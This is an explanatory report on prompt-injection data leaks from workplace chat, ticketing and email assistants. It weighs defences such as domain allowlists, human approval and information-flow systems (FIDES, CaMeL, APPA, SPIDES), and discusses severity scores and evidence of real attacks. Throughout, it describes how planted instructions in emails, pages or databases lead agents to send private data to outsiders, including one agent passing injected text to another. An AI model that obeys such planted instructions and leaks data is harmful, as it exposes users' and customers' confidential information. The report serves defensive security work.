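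They then tested different defences against one version of the attack, running each 30 times. A warning in the agent's instructions reduced successful leaks from 30 to 20. Marking the web page's text as untrusted had no effect, and the two measures together still allowed 17 leaks. A list of permitted domains prevented every leak, although the agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Lan and colleagues put the secret directly into the text the model read, gave the model very few other instructions, and did not clean the web page first. The 88% is therefore weak evidence about commercial assistants, which use stronger models and more safeguards. The comparison between warnings and the domain list is more useful, because the list does not depend on how well a model resists. But the test was easy for the list, since the attacker's server was plainly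 not on it. Lan and colleagues note that an attacker could go through a legitimate site instead, as happened with Google Forms in Superhuman and with Bing in Copilot.

Software can also look for private data in outgoing requests. This is less dependable than checking the destination, because the software has to recognise the data. Rahman and Kim built a filter that stopped the secret in every form it was designed to recognise, but a third of attempts succeeded when they tested other forms. The content filters in *Silent Egress* let nothing through, but the agent rarely or never tried to send the secret in those runs, so the result is poor evidence that the filters work.

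Limiting an assistant to a list of approved destinations interferes little with its work if it needs few of them. A support assistant that reads tickets and a help centre may need no access to the open web, while one that researches suppliers needs broad access. A list of approved web domains does not prevent leaks through replies to customers or comments on tickets.

### Asking a person first

The usual safeguard for replies and comments is human approval. It works well when a person has time to read what the assistant wrote and knows who should see it, but badly when requests come so often that people approve them from habit. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. Someone with less experience who has already approved dozens of messages that day is unlikely to do better.

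Lan and colleagues add that users often can't judge a web request even if they look at it, because an injected instruction can make the request seem technically necessary. Requiring approval also removes part of the reason for having an agent, which is why *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, counts reliance on people as a drawback.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest asking for approval less often. An assistant could read low-risk material without approval. It would ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files on the basis of outside text, and for much stronger approval before sending email or doing anything else that outsiders can see. The scheme is sensible, but the figures they cite for it come from conventional access control, and they did not test it on an AI assistant.

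An approval request is most useful if it contains facts the person can check, such as the recipient's full address and the exact text. It would also help if the request showed when the text draws on a file the recipient cannot open. An ordinary assistant has no reliable record of this, because once the model has read several messages together, nothing marks which ones contributed to its answer.

### One email task under information-flow control

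Information-flow control uses software outside the model to label data with its origin and permitted readers. The software carries the labels along as the assistant works and checks them before any data leaves. Computer scientists developed the approach in the 1970s for ordinary programs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applied it to AI agents in a system called FIDES.

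Suppose that Ana asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Ben. There are two such emails, one from a colleague, Carla, and one from a supplier, Dev. Both went to Ana and Ben. A system like FIDES would handle the task as follows:

1. The software labels each email. Carla's is trusted, and its permitted readers are Ana, Ben and Carla. Dev's is untrusted, and its permitted readers are Ana, Ben and Dev. Ana's request is trusted.
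2. The main model, which chooses the actions, receives a placeholder instead of the text of Dev's email.
3. A separate model, which has no tools, reads both emails and writes the summary. The software labels the summary untrusted, because Dev's text contributed to it, and permits only readers who were entitled to both emails. {Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Dev} leaves {Ana, Ben}.
4. The main model asks to send the summary, which it also knows only as a placeholder, to Ben. The software checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient came from trusted text. It also checks that every recipient is a permitted reader. Both conditions hold, so the email goes out.

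If Dev's email contained an instruction to send the summary to Dev, the main model would never receive it. Even if something else led the main model to choose Dev as a recipient, the last check would block the send, because Dev is not a permitted reader. Dev could still cause the separate model to write a false or empty summary, which Ben would then receive, because the checks only protect the confidentiality of the emails.

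The same rules can block harmless work. If Dev had written only to Ana, the permitted readers of the summary would be {Ana}, and the software would refuse to send it to her manager. Ana would have to approve an exception, or the company would need a rule that managers may read such email. Somebody has to write and maintain these rules, and a careless exception can reopen the leak.

Tasks are harder to secure when the next step depends on what an email contains. If Ana asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar whenever somebody requests one, the main model needs some information from the untrusted text. FIDES can restrict the separate model that reads the email to a yes-or-no answer. A malicious sender could cause the wrong answer but could not fit an instruction into it. An outsider who can see which actions the agent takes might still infer a little about the private data, and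 FIDES is not designed to prevent that.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack. In the tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no checks, and none succeeded with the checks on. But adding the checks to the ordinary agent cut the share of Slack tasks it completed from 93% to 20%, because reading almost anything untrusted stopped it from acting afterwards. FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the main model behind placeholders, completed 48%. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 handled the placeholders better, so some of the failures were due to GPT-4o rather than the checks.

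### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, makes the main model plan the whole task before the assistant reads any outside text. It builds on a design Willison proposed in April 2023, in which one model chooses actions and another reads untrusted content. Under Willison's design, if a user asked the assistant to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder, the model reading the email could still return an attacker's address, and the assistant would use it.

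In CaMeL, the main model turns the user's request into a short program. For the reminder, the program fetches the email, has the second model extract Bob's address, and sends the message. Special software runs the program and records that the address came from an email. Willison explains that this software can then send the message if the company's rules list the address as trusted, and otherwise ask the user. Text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the program is written before the assistant opens the email.

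*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's original task completion rate at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a later test of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, which may have lowered its completion rate.

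Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They split the work among several agents and protected each one with CaMeL, but set no rules about recipients. The average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by a still considerable 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Better models seem to cope better with planning in advance.

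The few remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of its instructions. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database reached the agent that sends messages, which also emailed the summary to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own plan, but the second agent's plan already included the attacker's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by passing data separately from instructions and keeping the data's labels. No attack then succeeded, but performance fell by another 3.2 points on average. Companies whose agents can recruit one another, as ServiceNow's can, would need this kind of protection across the whole group of agents.

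### APPA and recovery from a blocked action

Under strict labels, an agent that has read a confidential file or an untrusted email may have no permitted way to finish its task. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that responds to a blocked action by listing permitted ways forward. These can include completing a required step first, such as recording a legal clearance, running the data through an approved tool that removes personal details, or asking for approval that covers only that message to that recipient.

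APPA also lets an agent open a temporary copy of its conversation to read untrusted text. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, so the untrusted text never enters the main conversation. The software then discards the copy. As with FIDES, the answer may be wrong, so the company has to decide whether to trust it.

APPA checks labels twice, once before a tool runs and again when the result comes back. The first check covers what the tool is about to read as well as what the agent has already read. This matters for tools that read and send in a single step. In one example, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. If APPA looked only at what the agent had already read, it would find nothing confidential and let the tool run.

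Kravchenko and colleagues ran 1,320 test episodes with APPA's protection on, using three models, and no attack succeeded. In half of the episodes they told the model to follow instructions embedded in what it read, so the result does not depend on the model's own resistance. On AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, APPA completed 77 to 92 of every 120 tasks, compared with 100 to 117 for an unprotected agent. On the researchers' own set of corporate tasks, it completed 87% to 91%, compared with 88% to 93% with the restrictions lifted. The list of remedies accounts for much of this completion rate. When the researchers removed it for one model, completion fell to 35%.

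The 1,320 episodes were repetitions of only 44 tasks, so the absence of successes is weaker evidence than the total implies. If the episodes had been independent, it would suggest a true rate below roughly 0.2%. Kravchenko and colleagues also designed the corporate tasks to exercise APPA's features, which probably explains why it lost so little there. The unfavourable result on AgentThreatBench is a better guide to the loss, although some of those tasks failed only because the scoring required an exact phrase. APPA also depends on a correct description of what each tool reads and where it sends data. A mistaken description of Bing's image service would have allowed the SearchLeak request.

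Web pages are harder to label than email because one page can mix a shop's own text, customers' reviews and private account details. In SPIDES, a system by Zverev and colleagues, website owners label the parts of each page. SPIDES blocked every attack in a test with 28 specially built websites, even assuming that an attacker controlled the model's output whenever it had read untrusted text. It completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and asked the user only about actions that broke a rule. Before it could be used on real websites, their owners would have to add the labels.

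| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o, AgentDojo | None | 41–59%, depending on the type of task | 70–99% for an unprotected agent |
| CaMeL, retested in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 for SecureClaw |
| CaMeL in groups of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.2% on average | 21.6 points fewer on average, on a separate benchmark | 12.9% of attacks succeeded without it |
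| APPA, AgentThreatBench | 0 of 720 | 77–92 of 120 | 100–117 of 120 for an unprotected agent |
| APPA, its researchers' corporate tasks | 0 of 600 | 87–91% | 88–93% with restrictions lifted |
| SPIDES, specially built websites | None | 67–86% | 53–73% of attacks succeeded against an earlier browser defence |

The table shows that the cost varies widely, even for the same design. It can't show which design is best, because the benchmarks, models and rules differ.

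### Layers or guarantees

Nobody will use an assistant that isn't useful, which is a fair argument for layered filters. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* found that most of the defences it surveyed could not support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, and most inbox work is of this kind. Filters and training leave such tasks possible, and they have improved. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues without any other defence. Rahman and Kim found that the ChatGPT product resisted their attacks in all 48 valid trials, although GPT-4o had leaked the secret when they used it directly. They could not tell which of OpenAI's safeguards was responsible. Each extra layer also takes an attacker more time to get past, and some will give up.

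The argument for limits outside the model is that a determined attacker will adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as evidence of general robustness, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. They cite a large test in which people adapted their attacks and had some success against every leading model. A rule that blocks email to unapproved addresses works equally well against crude and sophisticated injections, and it keeps working when the vendor changes the model.

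Such a guarantee covers only what the rule covers. EchoLeak and ReLeak got past fixed rules because those rules did not cover what Teams and Bing did with an address. Garby and colleagues (2026) add in *The LLMbda Calculus* that designers often relax information-flow rules to keep a system usable, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions. A company that adopts such a system still has to list its outbound channels correctly and keep the list up to date.

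The evidence favours using filters and fixed limits on information flow for different jobs. Where an assistant can send private data to outsiders without a person's involvement, filters miss too many attacks to be relied on, and a fixed limit is worth having even if it prevents the assistant from completing some tasks. Where the assistant only drafts or summarises for someone who could already read everything, and its output can't trigger web requests, a successful injection does less damage and filters may be enough.

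### Settings for chat, tickets and email

Developers can already build some of this with Microsoft's Agent Framework, which includes mechanisms from FIDES. A company that buys a finished assistant usually can't add labels to it, but it can get part of the same protection by limiting what the assistant reads and where it sends data.

In chat, the safest arrangement is to let the assistant post only in channels without outsiders, with link previews off for its messages. If it has to answer in a channel shared with a supplier, it should search only that channel and material that the supplier may already see. An assistant that does not need the web should have no tool that opens web addresses. An administrator can check whether it has one by asking it to open a harmless page on a server whose logs the company can read. As the Rovo case showed, turning off web search does not prove that the assistant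 cannot open web addresses.

While handling a ticket, the assistant should have access to the requester's own records and published help articles, but not to other customers' tickets. Replies should stay as drafts until a staff member has seen the text and the full list of recipients, including anyone the customer added. Internal notes should be tested on a dummy ticket first. A database connector should be read-only and use an account that can read only the rows it needs. Programmers who handle tickets with a coding agent should leave auto-run off.

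Email assistants should draft messages by default rather than send them, and the app should show drafts without loading outside images. Administrators should not allow the "Don't ask again" option. If an agent has to send mail unattended, the company's software, not the model, should choose the recipient, from a list of staff addresses where possible. Replies to strangers should use fixed text or come from a model with no access to the customer database or the rest of the mailbox.

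## Severity scores and the evidence of real attacks

Few companies can change all these settings at once, so they have to decide which flaws matter most. Security teams usually start with a flaw's severity score and whether criminals are already exploiting it. For leaks through AI assistants, the scores reflect conflicting judgments about basic facts, and confirmed thefts are hard to find.

### What a CVSS score measures

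The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a base score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42895* (2026) lists the answers for one Copilot flaw. The attack could work over a network, was not complex and needed no privileges, but the victim had to take some action. The other four answers cover scope (whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component) and how badly the flaw affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

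That flaw let an attacker alter data but not read it. It scored 6.5, the same as SearchLeak, which let an attacker only read data. A score of 6.5 is "medium" in CVSS, but Microsoft uses a separate scale for its labels and rated both flaws critical.

The CVSS questions don't fit these leaks well. Version 3.1 allows only two answers on user interaction, "none" and "required". EchoLeak counts as "none", although no data leaked until an employee asked Copilot a question. Version 4.0 adds a middle answer, "passive", for victims who only use the product normally, which fits EchoLeak better. But when VulnCheck used version 4.0 to score Anthropic's Slack connector, it chose "none", even though the users in Rehberger's tests had asked the assistant to read a file.

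The access an attacker needs is also hard to rate, because a rater has to decide whether to count access to the product or access to the data. The attacker in PromptArmor's Slack AI test needed an ordinary account but no access to the private channel that held the key. The sender of the EchoLeak email needed no account, because Copilot acted with the employee's permissions.

The highest confidentiality rating is "high", which covers both one sensitive email and an entire mailbox. According to Aim Labs, EchoLeak could take only what Copilot had already fetched to answer the employee. SearchLeak has a lower score, although it arguably put more data at risk because it made Copilot run a search of the attacker's choosing.

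### Where the published scores disagree

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a severity score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the difference to the click the attack requires, which Microsoft counted as user interaction and the NVD did not.

Whether the victim must act is enough to change the base score by a full point. When harm stays within the flawed component, the score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. *CVE-2026-42824*, an entry on a site that tracks software flaws, lists Microsoft's answers to the scoring questions, which give an impact of 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*, where *u* is 0.62 if the victim must act and 0.85 if not. The result is about 2.84 or 3.89,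 which brings the rounded total to 6.5 or 7.5.

Microsoft's answer is correct because SearchLeak required a click. The NVD may have relied on Microsoft's short public description, which says an attacker could disclose information over a network but does not mention a link. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows how little that description conveys. It includes an AI-generated guess at the attack, labelled as hypothetical, that begins with a poisoned email or document.

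Another Copilot flaw, published on 22 May, has the same split in scores. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists an NVD score of 7.5, while *CVE-2026-42827* (2026), on the other tracking site, lists 6.5 with user interaction required.

The click that SearchLeak requires explains only part of the gap between its severity score and EchoLeak's. Without the click, SearchLeak would still score 7.5, so Microsoft must also have judged EchoLeak's impact to be wider. That judgment is hard to explain, since both attacks sent an employee's data to a stranger through another Microsoft service.

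VulnCheck scored the flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector 9.3, while Rehberger scored it 7.5. VulnCheck rated the impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems as high. A link preview cannot itself alter or shut down another system, so VulnCheck was presumably counting what an attacker might do next with a stolen API key. Rehberger's score is the one CVSS 3.1 gives a flaw that exposes confidential data without a click and does no other harm. CVSS 4.0 would give such a flaw 8.7, so much of the gap may come from the change of version.

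| Flaw | Published score | What the score turns on |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 9.3 (Microsoft) | Asking Copilot a question does not count as interaction; wide impact |
| SearchLeak | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | Whether the click counts |
| CVE-2026-42827 | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | Whether the victim must act |
| Anthropic's Slack connector | 9.3 (VulnCheck), 7.5 (Rehberger) | Harm to other systems, and probably the CVSS version |
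| Slack AI | None | No CVE found |

PromptArmor's demonstrated attack on Slack AI has no severity score. Its entry in a public copy of one attack catalogue links to no CVE, and web searches found none elsewhere. Slack had first called the behaviour intended. A company that ranks its risks by CVE score would therefore leave out this attack and any other that the vendor treats as a configuration issue.

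CVSS base scores do not estimate how likely an attack is. A separate system, EPSS, predicts the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It put SearchLeak at 0.5%, but that figure is of little use to Copilot customers because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers.

### What attackers are known to have done

Some security vendors treat high scores as evidence of attacks. In *Prompt injection explained*, Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks, lists critical flaws in Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and says they "demonstrate active production exploitation in 2025–2026". The score it lists for Microsoft Copilot, 9.3, matches that of EchoLeak, a flaw for which the US agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

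Nearly all the public evidence about chat, ticketing and email assistants comes from researchers' demonstrations. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, separates real incidents from exercises in ATLAS, its collection for AI systems. PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of ATLAS labels Cato's attack through Jira Service Management, Zenity's on Copilot Studio and PromptArmor's on Slack AI as exercises. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes SearchLeak as a proof of concept. Cato, Zenity, PromptArmor and Varonis all sell security products or services, which is a reason to be careful with their descriptions of the danger. It is less of a reason to doubt that the leaks worked, since the affected vendors confirmed or fixed many of them.

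People outside research labs have also begun to plant instructions for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a company that sells protection against malicious web content, found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The sites were real, but the attackers were trying to get money rather than read anyone's messages.

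A group aligned with Russia put injected text in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analysts use to examine code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). This could help the script escape detection, but it does not make an assistant leak data.

The closest match in purpose is a case in which Alibaba Cloud used injection to seek private data from other people's AI agents, though not through a workplace inbox or help desk. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company sent agents prompts asking for local data and for their operating instructions. The company gave the self-serving explanation that this was part of its measures against abuse, and said it would stop.

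There is less evidence from real email. KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* warns that injection can get past an AI's guardrails and compromise inbox data, but KnowBe4 sells email filtering and a product for managing the risks of AI agents. Counts from Microsoft's new email filter would better show how many emails containing injections arrive, although a quarantined email would show only that somebody had attempted an attack.

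Underhill (2026) reported on 13 August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. Such tools may soon reduce the skill needed to attempt an attack. The report appeared on eSecurity Planet, a trade site that also recommends security products and carries sponsored content. Developing a tool suggests that criminals intend to attack and expect a market for it, but it isn't evidence that they have stolen data.

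Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* quotes a November 2025 forecast by Google that in 2026 attackers would move from proofs of concept to "large-scale data exfiltration and sabotage campaigns" against companies' AI systems. Both Google and Tenable sell security services. By early December 2026, web searches had found no confirmed case in which criminals stole a company's messages or customer records by injecting text into its chat, ticketing or email assistant.

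Criminals have, however, stolen email through an assistant's connector without prompt injection. In September 2025, an attacker stole email from people who used a poisoned MCP server for Postmark, an email-sending service. PromptRiskDB classifies the theft as an incident. It was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampered with software the victims installed. The connector was malicious, so the attacker did not have to trick a model. An injection classifier would have had nothing to detect, but a limit on where the connector could send email might have stopped the theft.

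### Separate entries for injection and exfiltration

MITRE's best-known catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on computer systems, and security teams use it to label what they find. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) says that version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added techniques that target or use AI. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists Indirect Prompt Injection as a new technique, T1698, under "Execution", which covers ways to make a victim's system run an attacker's instructions. Direct Prompt Injection is T1699. The release also added the removal of data by AI agents, according to a Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

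Tamilselvan uses ReLeak to explain why MITRE lists injection and AI-enabled exfiltration separately. Injection depends on whether the assistant accepts a stranger's instructions, while exfiltration depends on what the assistant and its connected services can do with the data. In ReLeak, similar emails led to leaks through an image, a document and a program. A security team that recorded all three as "prompt injection" would miss that each needed a different fix.

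MITRE's ATLAS makes the same division. Its *Indirect* entry covers instructions that reach a model through a separate source, such as a database or website. Its *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* entry covers using an agent's tools to send data out, for example by sending email, editing documents or updating customer records. The second entry also applies when the tool itself is malicious, so it fits the Postmark theft, which involved no injection.

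ATT&CK is meant to describe what attackers actually do, so the new entries suggest that MITRE now considers prompt injection part of real attacks. The entries do not show that criminals have used it on workplace assistants. The release also includes a breach of Mexican government systems, but those attackers used AI to help them rather than tricking a victim's assistant.

### How much the lack of known victims proves

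A company could lose data in one of these ways without finding out. In ShadowLeak and in ReLeak's document attack, the request that leaked the data came from the vendor's servers, so the customer's network monitoring could not detect it.

The customer's own logs may not help either. To recognise an injection, an investigator needs to know which messages the model read before it answered, and the answer's citations can omit the malicious one, as they did in the Slack AI and EchoLeak attacks. ATLAS recommends logging each tool an agent uses, which would reveal an unexpected email or web request. It would probably not reveal a leak like EchoLeak's, because the employee's browser, rather than the agent, loaded the image. SearchLeak left better evidence because its instructions were in the link itself.

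Vendors can see much more. Microsoft runs Copilot, Teams and Bing, so once researchers had reported a route, it could in principle search its server logs for earlier use of it by anyone else. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* marks SearchLeak as not exploited. Microsoft made a similar statement about EchoLeak, and Slack made one about Slack AI. These statements are some evidence that the flaws weren't exploited, particularly because a vendor could lose its customers' trust if one turned out to be false.

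Vendors' reports that nobody was harmed would be stronger evidence if the vendors had explained how they checked. Vendors have an interest in reporting no harm, and a search for one known attack route would miss an attacker who used a different one.

Early repairs probably prevented some thefts. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak before the details became public, so criminals who read about them could not simply copy the attacks. Criminals had a better opportunity with Rovo, which was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings, and with Anthropic's Slack connector, which Anthropic had stopped maintaining before Rehberger published his. Copies of that connector run on customers' own computers, so Anthropic has no central log to search for victims. Slack's servers fetch the links, but to find victims Slack would have to distinguish web addresses containing stolen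 keys from the many other long addresses that people post every day.
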